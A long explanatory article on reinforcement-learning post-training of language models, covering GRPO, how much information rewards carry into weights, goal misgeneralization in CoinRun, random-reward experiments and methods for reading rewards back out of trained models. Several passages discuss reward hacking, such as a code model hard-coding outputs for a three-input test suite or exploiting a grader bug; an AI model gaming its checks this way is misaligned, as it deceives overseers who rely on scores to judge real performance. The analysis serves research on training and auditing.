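# Policies That Never Observe Their Own Reward Signal

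## How a language model is trained on a reward it is never shown

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program by trial and error. The program attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and a training procedure adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Companies that build large language models use these methods late in development. They first train a neural network to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, then usually give it examples of good answers to imitate. After that, the network attempts problems in mathematics, programming or conversation, and the companies change its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) based on its scores.

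The score is usually called a reward, a word that suggests a rat pressing a lever for a food pellet. The rat tastes the pellet, but in the standard set-up the reward never appears in the text a language model reads, either during the attempt or after it. The reward determines how far and in which direction the model's weights move. So it is not obvious what the model could learn about its reward, or how. It might learn something from the weight changes themselves, from clues in the course of a task, or from published text about how developers train models.

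### Policy, context, episode, grader, reward

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text about the size of a short word. Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again. The *policy* is the network, viewed as a rule that turns the tokens so far into probabilities for the next one. The *context* is the text the network has as input at a given moment: the prompt, its own earlier tokens and, if it can run programs or search the web, the text those return. An *episode* is one attempt at a task, from the prompt to the end of the output. The *grader* is whatever scores the attempt, such as a suite of software tests, a rule that compares the answer with a known solution, a second network that imitates human preferences (a reward model),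 or a person. The *reward* is the number the grader produces.

These terms map onto the older vocabulary of reinforcement learning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) defines the "state" as the prompt plus the tokens so far and the "action" as the next token, which the environment only appends to the text. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) uses the same scheme and specifies that every token earns zero except the special token that ends the output, which earns the whole score. By then the policy has no choices left in that episode, so even showing it the reward immediately could not change the answer being scored.

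### One training step

This section focuses on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *WildTrace* (2026) describes as widely used for language models. GRPO is a policy-gradient method, like the older REINFORCE and PPO. The "group" is a batch of answers to the same question.

| Stage | What the network reads | What only the training code holds |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question, in its template | The correct answer or the test cases |
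| Sampled answers | The question and its own answer so far | The other answers in the group |
| Scores | Nothing | The reward for each answer |
| Advantages | Nothing | The group's average, its spread, each answer's standing |
| Gradient | The question and a finished answer, once more | The advantage that multiplies the result |
| New weights | Nothing | The step size and the record of past scores |

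*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train a model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The prompt was a short template describing a conversation in which an assistant first reasons and then answers, each part inside its own tags, with the question at the end. The grader checked for the reasoning tags. The model could read this format requirement in the prompt, but the template didn't mention that the output would be scored.

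The policy receives the prompt but not the correct answer, and ordinary training software makes this separation easy to see. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for an open-source training library, lists the main parts of a GRPO step: generating answers, computing advantages, estimating how far the policy has moved from a reference copy, and computing the loss. A developer who supplies a custom reward function must write it to accept the prompts, the generated answers and every other column of the dataset. Hugging Face specifies that if the dataset has a `ground_truth` column, the trainer passes it to that function.

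For each question, DeepSeek's code sampled 16 answers of up to 32,768 tokens, a limit it later doubled. The policy wrote each answer without seeing the others. The code then scored each answer by adding an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weight. To judge accuracy, a rule checked final answers in mathematics, and a compiler ran programs against test cases prepared in advance. The policy never saw these scores at any point in training. Each training step covered 32 questions, for a total of 512 answers. Guo and colleagues report that after 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%.

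### The formula

The weights move along the policy gradient, which Han and Hu write, for language models, as

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,R(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $J(\theta)$ for the average reward that a policy with those weights would earn. The prompt $x$ comes from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, the answer $y$ comes from the policy $\pi_\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many such draws. The term $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the logarithm of the probability the policy gives the whole answer, which equals the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Its gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is a list with one entry per weight, and it points in the direction that would make this answer more likely. The reward $R(x,y)$ is a single number that scales the gradient,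 and a negative reward reverses its direction.

The reward multiplies the gradient of the log-probability and is not an input to the policy. For one prompt $x$, the average reward is the sum over all possible answers $y$ of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$. Changing the weights changes how probable an answer is but does not change its score, so differentiation acts only on $\pi_\theta$. The identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ then turns the sum back into an average over sampled answers, which the code can estimate. Training does not require differentiating the grader or knowing how it works inside, so the grader can be a compiler or a human annotator.

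Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the loss in one line of code, `loss = -(seq_log_probs * advantages).mean()`. The network computes `seq_log_probs` from text, while `advantages` comes from outside the network and is treated as a constant during the update.

That line has advantages where the formula has rewards. An advantage is the reward minus a baseline, which is some expected level of reward. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the answer reduces noise in the gradient without changing its average. The average stays the same because the probabilities of all answers must sum to one, so the upward and downward pushes cancel. GRPO uses the group's average score as its baseline. This baseline depends slightly on the answer, since each answer's score is part of the average, but Han and Hu show that the estimate differs only by a constant factor from one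 whose baseline leaves that score out.

Two further terms in GRPO limit how far the policy moves. One clips the effect of an update once a token's probability has shifted by a set proportion in the desired direction. The other penalises distance from the reference model, a copy that the optimizer does not update. According to Lambert, many recent recipes for reasoning models drop this penalty. PPO, the method GRPO is derived from, also trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward token by token, and uses its predictions as the baseline. The policy still does not receive the reward as input, but in some designs the two networks share layers, so training the value model to predict reward also changes weights that the policy uses.

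### Four answers to one question

Suppose the policy writes four answers and only the first is correct, so the scores are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The deviations from it are 0.75 and three times −0.25, and their squares add up to 0.75. Dividing by four and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.433, using the form that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes out. (Code that divides by three, as some statistical routines do, would get 0.5.) GRPO divides each deviation by the standard deviation:

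$$A_1=\frac{0.75}{0.433}\approx+1.73,\qquad A_2=A_3=A_4=\frac{-0.25}{0.433}\approx-0.58.$$

Every token in an answer gets the same weight. Tokens in the first answer get +1.73, including those in any mistakes the model made before reaching the right result, and tokens in the other answers get −0.58, including those in any sound steps.

Suppose each answer is one token long and the policy has only two tokens to choose from, the right one with probability 0.25 and a wrong one with probability 0.75. The network computes these probabilities from an internal score for each token. Averaged over the four samples, the gradient is +0.433 for the right token's score and −0.433 for the wrong token's. A single step of size one, far larger than any real step, would raise the probability of the right token for the same prompt from 0.25 to about 0.44. The reward of 1 that caused this change is recorded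 in a log file and is never part of the network's input.

The multiplier depends on the other answers in the group as well as the reward. In a group of sixteen, the size used in DeepSeek's runs, a reward of 1 becomes an advantage of +3.87 if only one answer is correct, but +0.26 if fifteen are. If all sixteen are right or all are wrong, every deviation is zero and the group's rewards don't change the model. Dividing by the standard deviation is contentious because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or almost never gets right. Lambert describes a variant that omits the division, which would make the advantages in the earlier example +0.75 and −0.25.

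In *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, Ringer compares training to a breeder who tells a hundred dogs to sit and breeds only from those that do. The breeder eventually gets a dog that sits on command, though no dog has ever been given a biscuit. A language model likewise never receives its reward, but a policy gradient edits a single network instead of selecting among a hundred, and the direction of the edit is calculated from that network's own answers, including the failures. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that trained agents do not aim at reward and suggests replacing the word altogether with "cognition-updater".

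### Designs in which the reward is an input

Some reinforcement learning agents do observe their reward. One example from theory is AIXI, an idealised agent that plans over every computable environment. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) defines a percept as an observation paired with a reward, and a policy as a function from the history of actions and percepts to the next action. Such an agent observes its reward at every step and chooses actions to maximise the total reward it expects to observe later. Intuitions about what "a reinforcement learner" wants often start from this picture, and they do not automatically apply to a network whose input does not include the reward.

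Practical systems can have the slot too. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained a recurrent network, one that carries an internal memory from step to step, and at each step fed it the new state of the environment, its last action, the reward for that action, and a flag marking the end of an episode. The memory persisted across several episodes of the same task, so the network could find out what paid and adapt with its weights fixed. On randomly generated decision problems with ten states and five actions, the trained network collected an average of 156.2 over ten episodes. Random play collected 100.1, and the best of the hand-designed learning algorithms 150.2. (Over a hundred episodes the best hand-designed algorithm came out ahead again.)

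Duan and colleagues also trained the weights by a policy-gradient method, so the reward both scaled the weight updates during training and served as an input to the network. Whether a language model sees its reward therefore depends on what developers put in the context, and they could show it the reward by including the score in the next prompt. Training small networks on slot-machine problems with and without the reward as an input makes the difference measurable.

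In a third design, *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the network the reward as an input but does not use it to scale the weight changes, the reverse of GRPO. It drops the policy gradient and trains the network to predict each action in recorded episodes, with the total reward from the rest of the episode included in the input. At test time the operator sets a target total, such as 1 for success, and the network produces actions like those that preceded such a total in the recordings. After each action the software lowers the target by the reward just received. In the Atari game Breakout this network scored 267.5, on a scale where 100 is a professional player, and an otherwise identical network without the reward input scored 138.9. In Qbert the input made no clear difference (15.4 with it, 17.3 without). With three training runs per game, the error bars are wide.

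### Three things that "learning about the reward" can mean

Suppose a model that writes programs is rewarded whenever its code passes a suite of tests that covers only three inputs. After some training, the model stops solving the general problem and writes code that returns the right output for just those three inputs. Whether it has learned about its reward depends on which of three claims is meant.

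The weakest claim is that the model *behaves in ways that were rewarded*. The formula alone can explain this. Answers with special cases scored well, so the update made them more probable. The model can have this habit without representing tests or scores anywhere in the network.

A stronger claim is that the weights hold information about the reward, in the way a worn stone step holds information about where people have walked. Someone who compared the model before and after training might be able to work out that special cases scored well, or even predict how the grader would score an answer it had never marked. But the model itself may have no way of using this information.

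A still stronger claim is that the model *holds a belief about the reward, and that this belief guides its choices*. The model would then write special cases because it believes the test suite checks only three inputs, and convincing it that the suite had changed should change the code it writes. Unlike information in the second sense, such a belief can be false. It also need not come from the weight updates. A later model may read the published description of DeepSeek's grader and come to believe it without ever having been trained with that grader.

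An observer could not tell which of the three was true from the finished program alone. Each requires different evidence: a record of what scored well, an attempt to recover the reward from the weights, or an experiment that alters the belief and checks whether the behaviour changes. Whether a policy can learn about a reward it never observes also has a different answer for each.

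## How much information about the reward reaches the weights

A policy gradient multiplies each answer's update by a single number. That number carries a limited amount of information, however many weights the update changes, which limits how much information about the reward the weights can hold. A few lines of arithmetic are enough to calculate this limit.

### The ceiling

Information theory counts in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand, and less on average if one was likelier. For a grader that gives 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, the average is the *entropy* of the reward:

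$$H(R)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A policy that succeeds one time in four, as in the worked example above, gets $0.25\times 2+0.75\times 0.415\approx 0.81$ bits per answer. A policy gets 1 bit if it succeeds half the time, 0.29 bits if it succeeds 95% of the time, and none if it never succeeds.

John Schulman turns this into a bound on the weight update in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article from an AI company that works on fine-tuning. Imagine an observer who knows everything about a training run except the grader's rule, and who tries to infer the rule from the change in the weights. For one answer, the change is proportional to

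$$G=A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The observer can work out the gradient without help, since it depends on the policy and the answer but not on the rule. Only the advantage $A$ is news. The data processing inequality, a theorem that no calculation on a message can add information to it, then gives

$$I(G;\text{rule}\mid\text{history})\le H(A),$$

where the left side is the information that the update carries about the rule, given everything that happened earlier in training. The gradient may have billions of entries, but each is the same unknown number times a value the observer already has.

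*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit of $k\cdot H(R)$ bits for $k$ scored answers to one prompt. Subtracting the group's average, dividing by its spread and clipping cannot raise this limit, because they use only the same $k$ scores. Four answers at a one-in-four success rate therefore carry at most 3.2 bits. The true figure can be lower. If the observer knows that each problem has a single correct number, and the four answers give four different numbers, then either one answer is right or none is. That leaves five possibilities, or at most 2.3 bits.

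The same calculation limits how much information a whole run can provide. Morris and colleagues trained on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 arithmetic word problems, with four answers per problem and three passes through the set. That makes 90,000 answers and at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes, the size of a few pages of plain text. The limit is lower still because the policy tries each problem twelve times. For an observer who knows that each problem has one correct number, the first success determines all later scores on that problem. This leaves thirteen possible outcomes per problem, worth 3.7 bits, and about 28,000 bits for the run.

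Thinking Machines counts one bit for each of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers, about two thirds of a megabyte in total. (DeepSeek added a format reward to the accuracy reward. If each was either 0 or 1, the combined reward had three possible values and the maximum is about one megabyte.) Supervised training, where the model learns to reproduce given text, provides on the order of one bit per token, so an episode of several thousand tokens could provide thousands of times as much information. Schulman warns that the low figure may apply only to policy gradients. An algorithm that also trained the agent to predict what it observes could get much more information from each episode.

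### What cannot get through

Some facts about the reward never reach the weights, however long training runs. GRPO's advantages show this most simply.

| Scores of four answers | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1000, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| −5, −6, −6, −6 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

GRPO standardises the rewards for each prompt's answers separately, by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. If every reward $r$ is replaced by $ar+b$, where $a$ is positive, the subtraction removes $b$ and the division removes $a$. A policy trained this way therefore cannot learn whether a correct answer earned one point or a thousand, or whether a wrong answer lost points. Because each prompt is standardised separately, it also cannot learn that a grader gives more points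 for hard problems than for easy ones. In the variant that skips the division, scaling up the rewards produces a larger step, but adding a constant to every reward still makes no difference.

The policy learns nothing from groups whose scores are all equal, as in the last two rows. With groups of four, 32% have equal scores when the policy succeeds 25% of the time, and 81% do when it succeeds 95% of the time, so the policy learns from fewer groups as it improves.

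The policy also gets no information about answers it never gives. Suppose a bug in the grader awards full marks to any answer containing a certain odd string. If the policy never writes the string, every update is the same as it would have been without the bug. Training still shifts the probability of unsampled answers, since the same weights produce all answers, but the shift doesn't depend on how the grader would have scored them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty graders, similarly notes that a policy cannot exploit a grader's error if it is too weak to produce the trigger.

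In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) calculate how many scored answers a policy needs in training, using a simplified, linear model of text generation. The number grows as $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the policy's initial probability of giving the right answer. A policy that guesses blindly at a twenty-digit number would need about $10^{20}$ attempts. If a grader instead checks the answer after each token, the policy has to get only one token right at a time, and the number of checks grows in proportion to the answer's length.

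### The coin at the end of the level

Even when scores vary and the policy explores widely, two different scoring rules can give the same score to everything it does. In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a randomly generated level and dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for touching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the right-hand end.

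A reward of ten points for the coin and a reward of ten points for reaching the end would have produced the same score in every training episode, and so the same advantages and final weights. More training of the same kind cannot distinguish the two rewards. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, used 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps. When the coin was moved, the trained agent collected it in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, which suggests that the trained agent mostly touched coins that happened to be in its path.

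A small change to the training levels can break the tie. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved generalization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

When several rules earn the same reward in training, something other than the reward determines which one the agent's behaviour fits. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend towards whichever goal is easier to learn. In one maze, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line and later offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although the reward had never favoured colour over shape.

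Ties like this occur whenever a grader compares a language model's answers with a key. A rule that rewards correct answers and a rule that rewards answers matching the key give different scores only where the key is wrong.

### Thirteen parameters

So far the argument has been about how much could get in. Morris and colleagues measured how much has to. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion weights, and used a variant of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a technique that freezes a network's weight matrices and trains small additions to them. For a model of about this size, ordinary LoRA trains some 3 million numbers at its smallest setting. Their variant, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix $W$ to

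$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Big)V^{\top}.$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from a standard factorisation of $W$ that picks out its dominant directions, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training sets only the numbers $v_i$, which many matrices in the network can share. With 13 such numbers at 16 bits each, the difference between the trained and untrained models takes 26 bytes to store.

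After GRPO training on GSM8K, the 13-parameter model answered about 91% of the test problems correctly, and a 120-parameter version answered 95%. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% and 84% at the same sizes.

It is less clear how much of the 91% is improvement. Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 76% in their text, which would make the gain 15 points. In their main results table, however, 76.0 is the score of a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. The 7-billion model starts at 88.2 and reaches 91.8 with 13 trained parameters, a gain of 3.6. The 76% in the text may come from the wrong row, though the figures needn't match exactly, because the table takes its baselines from another research group and covers training on a harder set of problems. Baselines on this test also vary with the prompt format and evaluation method. *Selective-Advantage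 Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) measured 84.6% for the untrained 3-billion model on 500 of the problems, well above the table's 76.0.

The gap between the two training methods doesn't depend on which baseline is right. On the table's harder tests, a set of six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 parameters raises the 7-billion model's average from 40.3 to 50.1, and training all 7.6 billion weights raises it to 55.2. The 40.3 and 55.2 figures again come from the other group, so the comparison is rough, but that is unlikely to explain a gain of nearly ten points.

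Twenty-six bytes are 208 bits. Whatever this model took from its grader fits into that space, a quarter of one percent of the 90,000 bits that the scores could have carried. (The researchers also picked the best of seven learning rates, a choice that could add up to three bits.)

Morris and colleagues argue that supervised training did poorly because a worked solution doesn't show which of its parts matter. The model has to learn the wording along with the arithmetic, and a tiny update can't store both. With a reward, the features of an answer that are associated with success accumulate over many samples, while the rest cancel out.

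The number of bits in the reward limits how much can be learned about the grader from the weights, but it doesn't limit how much training can change the model's behaviour. Most of the bits in ordinary text concern which word came next, and few bear on whether a solution works. A score carries very little information, but that information is about exactly what the developer wants to change. One bit is also enough to choose between two elaborate behaviours if the network can already produce both, because small changes in the weights can make large differences to the output.

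Morris and colleagues offer a similar theory of their result, in which the model may already contain the knowledge needed for the problems and training may only change its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. They found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Meta's Llama models to reach the same performance, and suggest that Qwen's earlier training may have included similar problems. Their evidence comes entirely from mathematics, so other kinds of task may need more trained parameters.

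### Rewards decided by coin toss

Behaviour can change even when the reward carries no information about correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for real rewards. The share of answers in which the model reasoned by writing code, without running it, rose from 65% to over 90%. Random rewards often produced no improvement in Llama 3 or OLMo 2.

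When a coin toss independent of the question and the answer sets each reward, the reward carries no information about the answer key. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that, with such a reward, replacing the key with any other leaves the probability of every possible training run unchanged. The reward therefore can't put any information about the key into the weights.

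Researchers disagree about why scores still rise. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to GRPO's clipping, which limits how much a token's probability can change in proportion to its current value. A likely token can therefore gain more in absolute terms than an unlikely one, and over many random updates this may amplify existing habits such as writing code. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, derive bounds on this bias and conclude that it is not a meaningful learning signal. They find that clipping makes the model's output more uniform, that uniformity alone doesn't guarantee better scores, and that similar gains occur in the Llama and QwQ model families. They argue that a model that is already strong gives fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce by accident.

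Others suspect that Qwen's training data included the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while a Llama model reconstructed 3.8%, and the gains from random rewards largely vanished on a competition from 2025. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) studies how random rewards could switch Qwen from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with standard evaluations and found that most had understated the untrained model's score, so part of the apparent gain may simply come from learning the expected answer format.

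Mao and colleagues avoided the memorisation problem by using newly generated arithmetic questions. They took two snapshots of OLMo 2, one from the end of its main training and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun training it on more carefully chosen text. They trained both snapshots on the same recorded answers with the same coin-toss rewards. In sixteen runs on answers recorded from the earlier snapshot, the earlier snapshot gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. The later snapshot's best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%. Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the starting weights.

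The wording of the prompt mattered as well. When Mao and colleagues replaced the question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best run from a somewhat later snapshot rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, the same snapshot stayed between 14.5% and 23%. These effects are erratic. Over twelve snapshots from the later stage of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. Lucky reinforcement sometimes seems to lead a model to use an ability it already had, so a jump in test scores after reinforcement learning is poor evidence that the weights contain any new information about the grader.

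### Two designs that let more through

Some training set-ups link the policy to the reward more directly than GRPO does. In one form of PPO, for example, the value model shares layers with the policy and is an extra output, or value head, on the same network. In a simple version, training reduces the squared error $(V-R)^2$, where $V$ is the predicted reward, with gradient $2(V-R)\nabla_\theta V$. This is again an unknown number times a list that the observer already has, so the ceiling of $H(R)$ bits per answer still holds.

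A value head changes which facts about the reward reach the weights. It has to predict the reward's actual level and scale, so its training depends on whether success earns one point or a thousand. When every answer in a group succeeds, training still corrects a prediction that was too low. Training also pushes the shared layers, which the policy uses to compute its next token, to represent how well the answer is likely to score.

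A value head still doesn't give the network a faithful copy of the grader's rule. Langosco and colleagues examined the value network, or critic, of their CoinRun agent on 950 images from the game. Its estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The policy didn't simply follow the critic, either. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the agent ran through it in all 114 trials that got that far. When several rules fit the training rewards equally well, the value head can learn the wrong one, just as the policy can, and the two can learn different rules.

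In the other design, the same network writes answers and grades them, and training then favours the answers it graded highly. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) develops theoretical guarantees for repeated rounds of such training. If the grading involves no randomness, an observer who knows the weights can run the grader and predict its scores, so the scores carry zero bits of new information about the grader. The policy already has as much information about its grader as any policy could, because the grading rule was in the weights from the start.

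If developers also train the network to judge answers by imitating written verdicts, the text of those verdicts can teach it the grader's standards. At around one bit per token, a 300-token verdict could carry 300 bits, compared with one bit for a pass-or-fail score. But learning to apply those standards when judging doesn't necessarily lead the network to apply them when it writes its own answers.

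### Selecting a concept and describing one

Any claim about what a reward can teach through weight updates alone is an inference from these results. It seems very unlikely that so few bits could encode a description of an unfamiliar grader in the network. A reward model with 7 billion weights at 16 bits each takes 112 billion bits to store, and DeepSeek's entire run could supply only a few million. The 208 bits in the 13-parameter model are too few to store a paragraph of plain text.

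A compact rule is a harder case, since 90,000 bits could in principle hold a fairly long set of marking instructions. But the bits come as verdicts on particular answers. Many of them record which numbers were right for which problems, and the update does not assemble the rest into a description of the rule.

Selecting something the network already has takes far less information. Picking one item out of a million takes 20 bits, because $2^{20}$ is just over a million. Suppose the model has learned from text the concept of a marking script that reads only the last line of an answer. A few dozen informative scores might then be enough to bring its behaviour into line with that concept, and the model would not have to learn from those scores what a marking script is.

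The limit in the coin game applies to this route too. Scores can favour one concept over another only if the two predict different scores for answers the policy actually gives. "Correct" and "what the grader marks as correct" predict the same scores until the grader makes a mistake on one of those answers. Until then, the choice between them depends on what the model was like before training.

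## Whether the reward can be read back out of the trained model

Even if the scores only select among concepts a model already had, the selection changes the weights, and someone may be able to infer what scored well from that change. This is easiest for someone who has both the trained policy and the frozen reference model it started from. For one common kind of training, a formula gives the reward from those two models, up to a constant for each prompt.

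### Running the training formula backwards

The formula applies when training includes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. For a prompt $x$, such training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. The number $\beta$ sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

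To find the best policy, multiply the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{R/\beta}$, then divide by the total so that the probabilities again sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof that no policy does better. Writing the objective in terms of $\pi^*$ gives

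$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the result has the same form whether the reward comes from human preferences or an automatic correctness check.

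Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the equation for the reward:

$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt. The observer cannot calculate it, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over the unknown rewards. No other method could recover it from the policy either, since adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. The formula therefore gives the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, but not between answers to different prompts.

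Suppose that $\beta=0.1$ and that a prompt has three possible answers.

| Answer | Reference model | Trained policy | $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.069 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.069 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Training doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, so A's reward exceeds B's by $0.1\times\ln 4\approx 0.14$, and C's reward is halfway between them. The rewards for A, B and C could have been 0.069, −0.069 and 0, or equally 5.069, 4.931 and 5. The observer also has to know $\beta$, because doubling both $\beta$ and every reward produces the same policy.

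The same equation describes a Bayesian update, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains. The reference model is the prior, the factor $e^{R/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the trained policy is the posterior. The observer recovers the evidence by dividing the posterior by the prior.

### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that training reached $\pi^*$, which can be far from the initial policy. With $\beta=0.1$, a reward gap of 1 between right and wrong answers multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A policy that began with a 25% chance of being right would end at 99.99%. The single large step in the earlier two-token example raised that chance from 25% to about 44%, which multiplied the odds by only 2.4. If training stopped there, the formula would give a reward gap of 0.087 instead of 1.

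Some training has no penalty. *BFS-PO* (2026) notes that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, removes it. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which presents a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped it because the policy and the reference model together did not fit in the memory of the two graphics processors used. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all of its probability on the highest-scoring answers. If one answer scores 1, answers that score 0.9 and 0 both end up with probability zero, so the observer can't tell them apart.

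Standard GRPO doesn't fit the formula even with a penalty. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) derives the policy GRPO reaches if training continues until the policy stops changing. Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the effective reward, and the gradient of GRPO's divergence estimate acts like a different penalty. The final policy still multiplies each reference probability by a factor that rises with the answer's expected advantage, which keeps the answers in order, but the factor is not $e^{R/\beta}$. With groups of two, each advantage is +1 or −1 however far apart the rewards were. Vojnovic and Yun show that correcting both the division and the divergence estimate restores the formula.

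The formula computes a reward for every possible answer from that answer's probability, even though a training run supplies at most one bit per graded answer, far too little to determine all those rewards. A real run never samples most answers, and for those the formula returns only the network's extrapolation, which may differ from what the grader would have given.

The formula returns a "reward" for any two models, even if neither was trained from the other using a reward. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) uses it to compare the base versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, which gives a reward that would turn one company's model into the other's. Very unlikely tokens distorted the raw ratios, so the comparison needed a correction. Recovering a reward from two models is therefore not evidence that anyone trained with it.

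### Inferring rewards from samples

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for inferring a reward from behaviour. Researchers developed it for robotics and control, and have more recently applied it to language models whose training reward they already knew, so they could check the inferred reward against the real one.

In an early attempt, *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million weights, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the grader. They then fitted new scoring functions to score non-toxic text above toxic text by a margin. These functions classified 84% and 89% of test sentences correctly. It is hard to tell how much of this accuracy came from the trained models, because the fitting drew on 1,500 sentences from a public dataset, half toxic and half not, and anyone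 could build a toxicity classifier from those sentences without a trained policy.

The results of Joselowitz and colleagues also show that behaviour only loosely constrains a reward. They saved the scoring function after each of 60 rounds of fitting, and eight of the saved versions sorted sentences about equally well but gave them quite different scores. Some penalised toxic sentences heavily, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) responded to this problem by estimating a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. The distribution should narrow as more pairs of answers come in, but only within the family of rewards they chose, which is weighted sums of fixed text features. If the real grader lies outside that family, the method can become confident in a wrong reward.

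Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) worked at a larger scale in *IR³*. They trained Llama-2-7B with each of five known reward models, then tried to reconstruct each reward using only samples from the model before and after training. For each prompt, they gave a scoring network one answer from the trained model and four from the original, and trained it to score the trained model's answer highest. A network that succeeds has learned what distinguishes the two models. The unknown $Z(x)$ cancels because all five answers share a prompt.

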